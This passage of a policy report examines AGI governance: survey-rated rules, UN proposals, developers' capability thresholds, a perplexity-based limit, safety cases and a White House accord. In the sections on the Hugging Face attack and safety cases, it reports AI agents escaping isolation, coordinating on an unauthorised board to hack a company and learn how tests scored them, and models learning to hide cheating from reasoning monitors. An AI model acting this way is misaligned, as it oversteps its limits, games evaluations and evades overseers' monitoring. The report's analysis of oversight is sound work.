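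The report gives the share of respondents who rated each rule 9 or 10, the two highest marks. Its summary groups the rules by who has to act but leaves out the scores. The table includes both the groups and the scores. It lists the off-switch rules under developers because they would have to build the switch.

| Who has to act | Highest-rated rules |
| --- | --- |
| Developers | An AGI cannot disable the human off-switch or prevent human intervention (75%); it identifies itself as AI, never as a person (74%); people and automatic systems can turn it off when it breaks its operating rules (70%) |
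| Governments | Check security and vet staff (59%); comply with a future UN convention (57%); adapt quickly as AGI changes (56%) |
| UN | Deter AGI arms races (66%); include AGI experts and ethicists in the agency's management (60%); watch for early signs of superintelligence (59%) |
| Users | Keep out unauthorised people and machines (73%); do not manipulate people by subliminal or psychological means (68%); support human development rather than treat people as commodities (51%) |

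Several of the most popular rules have little to do with the transition. One is that an AI must identify itself as AI, which any chatbot can do, and the EU's AI Act already contains a similar duty. Human supervision of recursive self-improvement and self-replication, the rule that deals most directly with an intelligence explosion, got only 41 percent. Real-time auditing through software inside the AGI got 29 percent, one of the lowest scores, even though Glenn had argued that a yearly audit would be useless for a system that keeps rewriting its own code.

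Sixty percent of respondents gave top marks to the three laws of robotics, which the novelist Isaac Asimov invented for his stories. The laws require a robot not to harm people, to obey them and to protect itself, in that order of priority. One respondent objected that Asimov himself repeatedly made fun of how badly the laws worked.

The wording of the rules seems to have affected their scores a lot. "An AGI must identify as AI" scored 74 percent, but a similar rule, that it must specify when an AGI has generated its output, scored 60 percent. Given that 14-point gap, smaller differences in the table mean very little.

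Some rules also appear to conflict. Two thirds of respondents strongly supported a ban on an AGI operating its own power switch, and almost as many wanted proof that it shuts down automatically when it breaks a rule. Both are possible only if something outside the AGI turns it off. Several respondents also warned that a shutdown could be harmful. Patients could suffer if the AGI was helping to run a health service, and an attacker could use the switch as a weapon. One suggested turning off separate modules instead of the whole system.

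### The preferred model of governance

The survey also asked how effective five models of global governance would be. These are the shares who answered "high" or "very high":

- a body of governments, companies, academics and other groups, with narrow AI systems that each carry out particular rules and report to people (51 percent);
- a UN agency for AGI that leaves some tasks to existing international bodies (47 percent);
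- AGI that emerges from many developers' work and that nobody owns (45 percent);
- a few internationally supervised centres for the most powerful chips, with equal access for every country in a treaty (42 percent);
- a UN agency with one division for narrow AI and another for AGI (41 percent).

The first model did best, with high ratings from 90 of 179 respondents, compared with 85 of 184 for the second. Since even the first model had barely more than half, the survey doesn't show a clear preference.

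The winning model uses narrow AI to monitor general AI. One respondent doubted that a narrow system could judge whether an AGI had violated an ethical principle, and thought it could at most track well-defined indicators. Another asked which people would receive the reports, and compared their job to one person being responsible for all the world's air traffic.

A checker can be less intelligent than the system it checks. For example, a program that verifies mathematical proofs is far simpler than an AI that finds them. But this works only for rules that people can state exactly. In the most hopeful scenario in Glenn's 2023 paper, the UN eventually uses an AGI to help govern other AGIs, because no less capable system can keep up with them.

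The Millennium Project's *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2023) lists a weakness for each of its early candidates for governing AGI. An agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites would be easy to understand but probably too static for AGI. A "TransInstitution", a mixed body much like the later winner, might be the most effective but would be the hardest to establish because the idea is so new.

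### What the ratings can show

The respondents were self-selected, so the percentages describe only the people who answered. Among those who gave their gender, 76 percent were men, and only 3 percent of participants came from Africa. The participants included Russell, two science-fiction authors and a former Chilean energy minister. The Millennium Project wanted this breadth because a treaty needs lawyers and diplomats as well as engineers. Such a group is good at finding objections but less good at judging whether a piece of software would work, and its comments are often more useful than its scores.

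The survey also measured mainly what people wanted. Someone who rated an off-switch 10 would like every AGI to have one, but the rating isn't evidence that a capable system couldn't get around it. Even the "effectiveness" ratings for the five models were opinions about institutions that don't exist.

Many of the rules would be hard to audit. For example, 45 percent of respondents gave the top rating to a rule requiring the ability to distinguish how people act from how they should act. As Goertzel pointed out in the first phase, a chatbot can already answer an ethics question well, so a written test would prove little about what it will do. Respondents raised the same problem about proof of alignment, and one noted that people can't prove this about one another either. Another objected that nobody could audit training data that runs to trillions of words or word fragments.

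The off-switch rule is easier to turn into a standard. The standard would have to name who may use the switch, set a maximum shutdown time, and state whether the shutdown must also stop copies on other companies' computers. An inspector could then demand a drill. Glenn had asked for conditions with "metrics suitable for audits", but the survey did not produce them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which helped fund the first phase, had suggested a more concrete measure, a limit on the number of calculations used to train a model, which an auditor can count. However, that number is only a rough measure of ability, as the EU's threshold shows.

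In the third phase, five authors, including Glenn and Goertzel, each wrote a scenario that runs to 2035. The scenarios range from failure to success, according to The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*. Scenarios can reveal that a rule depends on something its authors forgot, such as a country that stays outside the treaty, but not how likely each future is.

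### The former presidents' panel

The study led the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly to ask Glenn to form an expert panel. The Council consists of former presidents of the General Assembly and can't make decisions for member states. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025), a blog post by the futurist David Wood, compares it to Britain's House of Lords and dates its founding to 1992. Although the Council isn't part of the UN, Oneindia's *UN Flags Risks Of Advancing Human-Like AI, Calls For Urgent Action* attributed the panel's warning to the United Nations itself.

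The panel published its report on 28 May 2025. According to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025), the panel's nine members, who served in a personal capacity, included Russell, Tallinn, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Lan Xue from China. At least five of the nine, including Glenn, had already contributed to the Millennium Project's study, so the panel's report is not independent support for the study's results.

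The panel wanted the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI. Glenn, in *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, lists four proposals for it to discuss:

1. A global observatory would track research relevant to AGI and give governments early warnings.
2. An international system would collect best practices and certify AGI as secure and trustworthy.
3. A UN framework convention would set shared objectives, with flexible protocols for managing risks and sharing benefits fairly.
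4. A feasibility study would examine whether the UN should have an AGI agency.

In the last item, the panel requests only a study, although people sometimes describe the item as a call for an agency. The panel's request was thus more cautious than the survey questions, which covered how a UN agency should license AGI, inspect its code and intercept chip deliveries to repeat offenders.

The observatory is the easiest proposal to carry out, and it would be useful under almost any view of the transition. But an observatory that relied only on published papers would have learned late about the acceleration at Anthropic.

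Certification is the hardest proposal to carry out. The panel wants to verify that an AGI shares human values and does not deceive people, but no test can yet establish either. Auditors already have methods for checking secure development, so a certifier could start there, but a certificate for security alone wouldn't justify calling an AGI "trustworthy".

A framework convention sets general aims and leaves the details to later protocols, which makes it easier to sign and to update. Countries adopted the framework convention on climate change in 1992, but its first protocol with binding emissions targets came into force only in 2005. If a convention on AGI followed the same timeline, its specific rules would come into force 13 years after countries adopted the general ones.

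Glenn answers such doubts by citing the Cold War. In an article for the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence*, he argues that shared fear of an uncontrolled nuclear arms race led to agreements, and that fear of an AGI race should do the same. The best reply came from a respondent to his own survey, who said that governments have struggled to enforce treaties on land mines and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, all of which inspectors can physically examine, and that AGI would be much harder to inspect.

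### What the UN has done since

The UN's main initiatives on AI grew out of the Pact for the Future, not Glenn's panel. Member states adopted the Pact in September 2024, eight months before the panel reported. In a UN transcript, Secretary-General António Guterres presents one of these initiatives, an independent scientific panel with 40 members, as a follow-up to the Pact. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the scientific panel.

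The other initiative is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments meet companies, researchers and campaigners. Under draft terms from June 2025 (United Nations, 2025), it would meet once a year for up to two days, hear the scientific panel's annual report and discuss topics such as human rights and the compatibility of national rules. Annalena Baerbock, President of the General Assembly, opened the launch meeting that September. *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' recording of a later opening session, mentions thousands of participants and about 1,600 written contributions. Such a forum can help countries understand one another, but it can't license or certify anything.

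The scientific panel comes closest to the proposed observatory, but its subject is much broader. Glenn's slides from May 2026 quote Bengio as saying that the panel unfortunately has no working group on AGI. One group deals with misalignment and related safety problems. According to Bengio, most members worried more about current harms, inequality and human rights, and some resisted hypothetical subjects, including ordinary academics as well as members with ties to industry. He expected the panel's report to mention deception by AI but not the loss of control that might follow.

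When the panel published its report, the United Nations quoted Ressa as calling the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" too high. Her statement shows that the panel's leaders could discuss extinction, but not that the 40 members agreed on how AI might cause it.

The special session was still only a request in May 2026. The Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024), which had 230 signatures, requested one before Glenn's panel existed. *A Necessary Precaution* (Fucsko, 2026) discusses a Club of Rome open letter that made the same request. Glenn's slides for May still listed the session among possible actions for member states, along with a draft treaty that the Future of Life Institute was working on.

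In 2023, Glenn thought a treaty and a system to enforce it might take ten or twenty years. In his later slides on the UN, he wants work on a special session, an international agency and national licensing to be finished within three years. Three years might be just in time if self-improving AGI is five years away, but it would be too late if his lower estimate of two years is right.

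## Which capability limits and safeguards should a developer meet before going further?

Before building a more capable model, a developer should be able to show that people can monitor it, contain it and stop it. The leading companies' policies are weaker. They tie safeguards to measured abilities, but they define the threshold for automated AI research very differently, and Anthropic has dropped its pledge to pause when safeguards aren't ready. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that all developers agree on a common limit, but hasn't yet suggested where to set it.

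### From a measured ability to a safeguard

Most of these policies take an if-then form. If a model reaches a specified capability threshold, the company must put specified safeguards in place before going further. For example, a company could decide that once a model can break into well-defended computers by itself, the model may run only on machines without an internet connection. The company makes this decision before it has a valuable product to lose. People who disagree about when the ability will arrive can still agree on what to do when it does.

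Twelve companies published frontier AI safety policies after an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that these policies tend to include plans to test models at their full ability and to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are in place. Testing at full ability matters because a weak test can fail to show that a model has crossed a threshold, as GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest.

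Crossing a capability threshold doesn't necessarily stop development. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The classification required stronger safeguards, and OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. The release was consistent with OpenAI's policy if the safeguards were good enough, but the public mostly had to trust that they were.

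### When does AI research count as automated?

The table compares three developers' rules for AI that speeds up or takes over AI research. The rules come from version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company and level | Threshold | What then falls due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | A model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI plausibly helps to fit two years of progress into one | Risk reports, and plans for closer monitoring, better security and alignment tests |
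| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Security against criminal groups and insiders |
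| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Security against most attacks by states, and a safety case before large-scale internal use |

METR found that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled. That is about enough to meet Anthropic's threshold and probably Google DeepMind's acceleration level, though the word "substantially" in Google DeepMind's definition leaves room for argument. But it is less than half the fivefold speed in OpenAI's "Critical" level, the only level in the table that requires a halt.

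OpenAI's halt could also come late. If a model generation that took 20 weeks in 2024 took only four weeks, and OpenAI waited three months to be sure the pace would last, about three new generations would appear before the halt began. The halt might begin earlier if OpenAI developed a superhuman AI researcher, which is the other route to "Critical". The framework's wording may also change soon, because OpenAI began rewriting it in August (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). In September the company admitted that it doesn't know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, 2026).

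Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that its threshold is a doubling of progress in AI capabilities, not of researchers' productivity. The distinction matters because employees reported becoming about twelve times as productive while the company's progress only doubled.

Anthropic decided on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the decision in an amended stock-market filing, but found no separate announcement. The company based the decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was not certain of this. Both statements can be true, because a company's progress can double before any of its models can replace its researchers.

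Using forecasts is sensible because an acceleration shows up in test scores only after the research behind it has been done. In the same filing, Anthropic admitted that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check the forecasts, because Anthropic hasn't said which future models they cover or how much it expects those models to speed up its research.

Meeting the threshold mostly triggers plans. Anthropic intends to record all critical development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. It also plans security research and more systematic alignment tests. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", but he thinks the opportunities it gives senior managers and the board to veto big advances may matter.

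### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

The policy used to be stricter. Anthropic had promised not to train or release more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards, even if that meant pausing. If a model crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, Anthropic also had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed this threshold. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect two weeks later, dropped the promise.

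Anthropic now says it would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The company blamed the change on the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal rules. Its policy still contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic won't commit to following them alone.

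Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. But he accepts that people easily got the impression that the promise was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible. Mowshowitz replies that people relied on the promise when making important decisions, and that breaking it makes later agreements between companies, or with governments, harder to trust.

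The argument from competition is serious, because if the most careful company stops and the others carry on, less careful companies will build the most capable models. But if every company has an exemption like Anthropic's, the first one to go ahead frees all the others to do the same. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a milder exemption, which allows it to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce that it is doing so and remain more protective than the rival.

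Anthropic has since slowed down without a pledge to do so. In November it delayed the first phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its safeguards. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no safety incident prompted the delay. This is some evidence that a company can act responsibly without a binding rule, but outsiders can't rely on that because the company can decide differently next time.

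### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a common limit that developers would commit not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI. OpenAI published his essay along with previously secret figures. In it, he measures models by log-perplexity, where a lower score is better. During pretraining, the first phase of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

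Log-perplexity on text or code the model hasn't seen before is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the model always gave the correct token a probability of 50 percent, its log-perplexity would be 0.69 in natural logarithms. Undoing the logarithm gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens each time.

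The table shows Pachocki's figures. He doesn't specify the logarithm's base, so the third column assumes natural logarithms, which researchers normally use.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Effective choices per token | What appeared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.2 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
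| The model that began to solve open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking proofs |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, but Pachocki expects transformative abilities |

The difference between 2.5 and 2.0 choices compounds with every token. On a typical passage of 10 tokens, a model at 0.70 would give the correct text about 8 times the probability that GPT-4 gave it, and on 100 tokens, about 1.3 billion times. The next window is also close, since the step from the mathematics model to 0.70 is only 0.06, compared with 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

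Pachocki argues that new abilities come mainly from pretraining and that nobody can tell beforehand which ones will appear. After OpenAI upgraded to the model at 0.76, answers to long-standing mathematical questions came one after another. He thinks the same could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, because people in that field have often missed simple ideas for years. AI would also help with alignment and monitoring, but he doubts it would help fast enough.

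This hasn't happened yet. OpenAI's scores improved much faster in 2026, but Pachocki attributes most of the improvement to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only a smaller part to automation. AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

He therefore wants developers to agree on how to test models in the next window, and to have people look for weaknesses in the safety cases by the time anyone first uses the models. An industry standard would then set a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and state what developers must achieve before crossing it. His example of such a requirement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

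Perplexity has an advantage over the EU's threshold for training compute because it measures the result of pretraining, regardless of how efficiently a developer trained the model. The thresholds that Du and colleagues found also independently support the idea that abilities appear at particular scores.

### What perplexity misses

Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses. One is that developers use different training data and tests. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which competitors don't have and which is a poor guide to the general abilities of older models such as GPT-3.

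Developers also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one splits the page into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00. Developers could avoid this discrepancy by dividing the loss by the number of characters instead, but they would still have to agree on which text to use for the test.

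Another weakness is that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Pachocki also accepts that it misses improvements made after pretraining, especially step-by-step reasoning, and this seems the most serious problem for a limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they came out almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

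The last weakness is that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some of what people write is unpredictable, so even a perfect model couldn't reach zero. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38 percent of the avoidable error if the minimum were 0.60, but only 13 percent if it were 0.30. A tiny improvement near the minimum could therefore represent a large gain in ability.

Some outside critics raise similar points. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief doesn't consider different companies' scores directly comparable. Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, which is true but less relevant, since the limit is meant to track ability. Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it, and OpenAI admits that its test sample was small. Eliezer Yudkowsky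 objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. This is also Pachocki's reason for caution, but it means that developers can't use the score to work out what to prepare for.

A limit would also give developers, who usually want high test scores, a reason to score lower when they are near it. A developer could, for instance, train on less of the kind of text used in the test and add the missing skills later. Any common limit would therefore also need tests of what the finished system can do.

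Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the figures and called perplexity a natural measure to track. Mowshowitz wants every leading developer to publish its scores, even if people can compare them only within one company at first. Those scores would already be useful as an early warning, but a common limit needs more than published scores. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki did not specify the milestone for monitoring, how to measure it or who would verify it, so his proposal is so far only the outline of an if-then rule.

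### Limits relative to people

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the proposal in a post on 30 November, according to Anews. In the post, OpenAI proposes two principles: there should be limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

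They want the first threshold to focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. They also write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. But they give no number or date and do not say whether OpenAI would respect a limit that its competitors rejected.

Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, is a bad way to compare models with people, although Altman and Brockman call it their closest approximation of a model's IQ. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had people guess the next token, and even a small version of GPT-3 did better. By this measure, models were superhuman before they could reliably do school mathematics. A capability limit defined relative to human performance would need other tests, such as the profiles that Burnell and colleagues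 proposed, which compare AI with a representative sample of adults.

### The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI cites one of its own pauses as a reason for common standards. The pauses began after its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026, during a test of how well they could attack computer systems. According to Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and another still in development, and some of the tasks were deliberately impossible. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they found a way online and reached a limited amount of Hugging Face's data and several accounts.

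METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to Профиль, the models expected to find answers to their tasks there, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scoring them. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public, OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers.

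In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was tightening its isolation and monitoring. It had also put a two-week pause on some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company said it was reacting not only to the attack but also to signs that Astra might reach the "Critical" level. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that the affected work would wait for as long as it took to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

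The August measures were not enough. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after press reports of further incidents. In one, an agent again got around the restrictions on its internet access, this time during training. The pauses show that a company can stop expensive work without being legally required to. But a threshold is meant to make a company stop before its safeguards fail, and OpenAI stopped after they had failed.

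### What a safety case must show

A safety case could close that gap. In industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, operators have to argue, with evidence, that an installation is safe enough before they run it. An AI developer would have to make that argument for a specific model and a specific use. It might claim that 1,000 copies of a model can safely do AI research on certain computers for a month.

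The easiest argument for a model's safety is that it isn't capable of serious harm, but that argument no longer works once the model is rated "Critical" in cybersecurity. The developer then has to show that the model wouldn't try to cause harm, or that the safeguards would stop it if it tried.

On alignment, the developer must show that the model respects limits even when they prevent it from finishing its task. The agents in July broke such limits to finish theirs, apparently without any hostility to Hugging Face. Tests of single agents might have missed the danger, because these agents shared information and acted as a group. Good behaviour in tests is also becoming weaker evidence, since Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when someone is evaluating or training them. For now, alignment probably deserves the least weight in the developer's case.

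Monitorability is easier to test. Developers can have a model attempt forbidden actions in a safe environment and measure how often the monitor detects them. Chain-of-thought monitors work well when a model writes out its plans, but only if the writing reflects what the model is really doing. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. A developer therefore also has to show that training hasn't taught the model to hide its reasoning.

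New designs could also make reasoning harder to read. Anthropic now checks how major changes to its algorithms affect monitorability before using them in training, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. This is a good rule for AI that does AI research, because the most efficient design it finds might reason in a way people can't read.

The attack left a long record, but OpenAI didn't act on it in time. If a monitor had wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of the 70,000 messages, a small team could have checked the roughly 70 false alarms in a day. With ten million messages a day, the same monitor would produce 10,000 false alarms daily. A safety case should therefore state how long it takes a person to see a real alarm, as well as how many real incidents the monitor catches. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the computing power the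 monitored models use.

Isolation failed in July and again in September. On 18 November, OpenAI described newer measures. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company now trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. This is better than isolation alone because it includes a response if isolation fails. But a developer can't show that it works by testing it with last year's model, since a more capable one may find a flaw that the old one missed. Someone has to attack the isolation with tools at least as capable as the new model, before that model has any incentive to escape.

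Security matters because anyone who steals a model can run it without any of the developer's monitors or filters, so the rest of the safety case no longer applies. Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The repairs are reassuring, but it is alarming that there were so many issues to fix. The threat can also come from inside, as in the July attack, when the models first found flaws in OpenAI's own systems.

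The developer must also show that it can stop the model. OpenAI's system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Hugging Face recorded an action every 22 seconds on average, so a 35-second stop would have allowed only one or two more. But nobody can give the instruction until they know something is wrong, and OpenAI found out from an attack that was already public. A convincing case would include surprise drills that measure the time from a model's first forbidden action until its last copy stops.

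## Who would set, check and enforce such standards?

At the end of 2026, American developers mostly write their own safety rules and choose who checks them. No American agency has a specific power to stop a company from training a more capable model, though state laws require large developers to publish their rules and report serious incidents. A treaty could go much further, but none exists.

A standard needs somebody to write it, somebody to check whether developers follow it, and somebody to penalize those that don't. The table compares the main candidates by what they can inspect, compel and punish. The last three rows are only proposals.

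| Candidate | What it can inspect | What it can compel | How it can punish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside evaluators inside a company | Much of what an employee sees | Nothing | A critical report, perhaps with redactions |
| White House accord | The company's controls, through an auditor it chooses | Nothing | Nothing |
| California and New York | Safety plans and incident reports | Publication and reporting | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
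| EU AI Office | Documents and models | Steps to reduce a risk | Fines of up to 3 percent of turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |
| US testing centre, as OpenAI proposes | The most capable models | Tests, but no delay to a release | Unclear |
| US agency, as Anthropic's chief executive proposes | Models, including those in internal use | A halt to training, use or release | For Congress to decide |
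| Treaty on superintelligence | Chips and data centres | Limits on training | For member states to decide |

### Why developers race

In July 2026, employees of several AI companies signed a letter asking for ways to "pace" development. According to Fortune (2026), many of them wanted the option of a pause, but not a pause yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each gain by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did.

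Suppose developers A and B can each slow down for safety or race ahead. In the table, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B.

| | B slows down | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Whatever B does, A does better by racing, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. A mutual promise to slow down doesn't help much if neither can see whether the other is keeping it.

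Verification can remove the incentive to cheat. If both have agreed to slow down and A cheats, A gets 4 if nobody notices. If an inspector notices early enough, B starts racing too and A gets only 1. With a probability p of detection, A can expect 4 − 3p from cheating, which is less than the 3 it gets from complying once p is above one third. If A is also fined 2 points when caught, p only has to be above one fifth. Inspection and punishment can therefore partly replace each other, but no fine deters a developer who is sure it won't be caught.

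In June, Anthropic proposed a scheme along these lines. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the scheme would let developers verify that rivals had slowed down and that nobody was using the slowdown to get ahead in secret.

The numbers in the table are invented, and much of the disagreement about slowing down is about what they should be. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers, winning the race has a negative payoff, and A should stop even if B doesn't. If the danger is small, both developers may be better off racing, in which case there is no dilemma to solve.

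Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks caution also brings rewards that a table like this leaves out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says after a few such messages, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This may work for practices that are easy to adopt, but it is less likely to work for one that would lose a company its lead.

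### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). Companies would first give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to their models and training processes. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. Today's models do show such behaviour, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

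Anthropic committed to the first step by itself, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he didn't name any policy.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. But those supervisors work for an authority that can punish the bank, while evaluators invited by a company can only report what they find or leave.

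Evaluators' funding is another concern. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. It also objects that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. The Accenture contract seems the more serious problem, because a firm has a strong reason not to upset a client that pays it $200 million a year. METR's record is fairly reassuring, since it openly doubted Anthropic's claim to be below its own threshold for accelerated research.

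### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

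Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- monitoring of its models for dangerous abilities and for unintended hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent directors who receive the reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits. The accord's four layers don't require anyone to publish the results, and they don't mention self-improvement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

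The accord may still prove useful. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a passage saying it may later make sense to turn the steps into law. Companies that already have auditors and board committees would find it harder to argue that such a law was impossible to follow.

An executive order of the same day directed federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and called for a federal definition within 60 days. If the term covers all AI, it can't also mark the point where stricter rules start to apply.

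Since then, Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. It has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and is moving over 100 more, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It has also delayed its next model. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all kept releasing frontier models in the autumn. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). These releases don't break the accord, because it doesn't limit the pace of development.

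### State laws

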